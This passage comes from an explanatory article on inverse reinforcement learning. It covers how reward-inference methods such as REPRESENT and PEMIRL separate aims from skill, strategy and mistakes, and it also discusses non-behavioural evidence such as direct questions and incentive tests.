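The last row of the table shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The version with neither assumption inferred almost worthless rewards, but it was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do after the walls moved. Its accuracy for the optimal demonstrator was 72%, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. The network may have learned to predict behaviour while making little use of the reward, as in the first explanation in the earlier table. Accurate predictions in a changed environment are therefore not enough to show that an algorithm has found what someone wants.

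All the demonstrators were simulated. Shah and colleagues call the assumption that a person plans consistently across tasks very strong. People often have rules of thumb for particular tasks, so a bias learned from someone's driving may not apply to their cooking.

*Supervised Reward Inference* also learns the relationship between behaviour and reward from data. Its guarantee for general kinds of behaviour requires the training demonstrations to come from the same distribution as the ones it has to interpret, so the people behind both sets must err in the same way.

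### When skill, aims and circumstances all differ

Real recordings often combine these problems. For example, two racing drivers may differ in ability, aims and car. If each driver drove both cars, the observer could separate the car's effect from the driver's, but would still need an assumption to separate ability from aims.

Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, address differences in skill and strategy together. Their method, REPRESENT, adopts Chen and colleagues' split of each reward into a shared task reward R₀ and an individual strategy reward R̃ᵢ:

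Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢR̃ᵢ,

where αᵢ is a weight that the researchers set.

REPRESENT first learns an initial reward and policy for each strategy. It then adds increasing amounts of noise to each policy, records the results, and fits a smooth curve that relates the noise to the initial reward. Finally, it trains R₀ and the strategy rewards so that their sum over each noisy recording matches the curve. A penalty keeps the strategy rewards small, and another term is meant to make them distinguish the strategies.

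REPRESENT uses noise to handle differences in skill and a penalty to handle differences in aims. Both depend on assumptions that the recordings can't confirm. The first is that performance falls as noise increases, as in D-REX. The second is that individual strategies matter little compared with the shared task, which is similar to the assumption behind IRLEED's penalty on biases. If all the demonstrators share a bad habit, REPRESENT will tend to treat it as part of the task.

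In tests with two strategies per robot, the learned task rewards correlated closely with the true ones. The first three columns of the table show these correlations for REPRESENT and two other methods that learn from imperfect demonstrations. The last two columns compare the demonstrators' average score with that of an agent trained on REPRESENT's task reward.

| Robot | REPRESENT | SSRR | D-REX | Demonstrators' score | Trained agent's score |
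|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 1,393 | 1,692 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1,208 | 3,540 |
| Double pendulum | 1.00 | −0.27 | −0.39 | 1,040 | 9,351 |

The task and strategy rewards are less cleanly separated than the correlations suggest. In Hopper, an agent trained on the task reward plus the second strategy reward scored 2,893 on the true task, compared with 1,692 for the task reward alone. In HalfCheetah, adding either strategy reward also raised the score. So the strategy rewards seem to contain part of the task. Removing the penalty that keeps the strategy rewards small slightly raised the score of the Hopper agent trained on the task reward alone, to 1,785, but lowered the scores of both strategy agents.

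The simulated demonstrators also suited the method, because they were trained on the sum of the task reward and a reward for behaving distinctively. In a small test with human demonstrations, experimenters used a keyboard to control a simulated robot arm, which moved a kettle by pushing its body or holding its handle. On a scale where 0 is perfect, the agent trained on the shared reward scored −106, compared with −123 and −174 for the demonstrations. REPRESENT can be used only when the strategy in each recording is known, and Xue and colleagues have not yet tested it on a physical robot.

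Yu, Yu and colleagues introduce PEMIRL in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019). The method learns from demonstrations of many related tasks, then infers the reward for a new task from one demonstration. It represents what distinguishes each task, such as the position of the goal, by a hidden *context variable*. Training uses neither labels for the context of each demonstration nor the transition probabilities.

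PEMIRL learns to infer the context from a demonstration, and it also learns a reward and a policy that depend on that context. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that methods of this kind keep the context informative by maximising the mutual information between the context and the behaviour it produces. The tasks share states and actions, but may differ in their starting points, transition probabilities and rewards.

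One demonstration can be enough because the earlier tasks have shown how rewards tend to vary. If every earlier task involved reaching some point in a maze, only the location of the new goal is unknown. In the example of the two rooms, an observer who had learned that people care about rooms and never about buttons would have no reason to infer r'.

To test transfer, Yu and colleagues changed the environment after the demonstration. In one test, the demonstrator reached a new goal in a maze with a wall on the left, and they then moved the wall to the right. An agent trained on PEMIRL's reward went round the wall, while the best competing method, which learned to imitate without a reward, got stuck at it. In another test, the demonstration showed a simulated four-legged robot walking forwards or backwards, and they then shortened and disabled its two front legs. The agent trained on the learned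 reward turned to face the right way and walked on the two working legs, while the imitation method failed.

These tests are good evidence that PEMIRL can separate a goal from the movements that achieve it, but not that it can separate a goal from a mistake. PEMIRL models each demonstrator as noisily rational for the task, so if a false belief leads a demonstrator to the wrong place, the method may infer that this place was the goal.

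### Evidence from outside the recordings

A task with a known reward can show how someone plans. Suppose we pay the person who stays in L a large sum for each step in R. If they want L and are competent, they move to R for the money. If they want R but always act to get the lowest possible return, they stay in L, because the payment makes the return in R even higher. This test works if the person wants the money and plans the same way with and without it.

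Asking people what they want is often easier. But an answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that it is sincere and well informed. Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on details as small as the order of the questions. A direct question such as "Do you want to be in L or R?" can still resolve an ambiguity that no change of environment would. Direct questions are less useful for finding out exactly how someone weighs lap time against tyre wear.

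Watching the same person repeatedly can help expose a false belief. Someone who wants R and thinks button 1 leads there will probably try button 2 after a few failures. If they keep pressing 1 after seeing what it does, they are more likely to want L.

Improvement with practice provides similar evidence. If a person chooses R 55% of the time on the first day and 90% after a month, R is probably their aim, assuming that practice makes people better at getting what they want. Comparing beginners with experienced people could give the same information, as long as both groups share an aim and the experienced people haven't just picked up a common habit.
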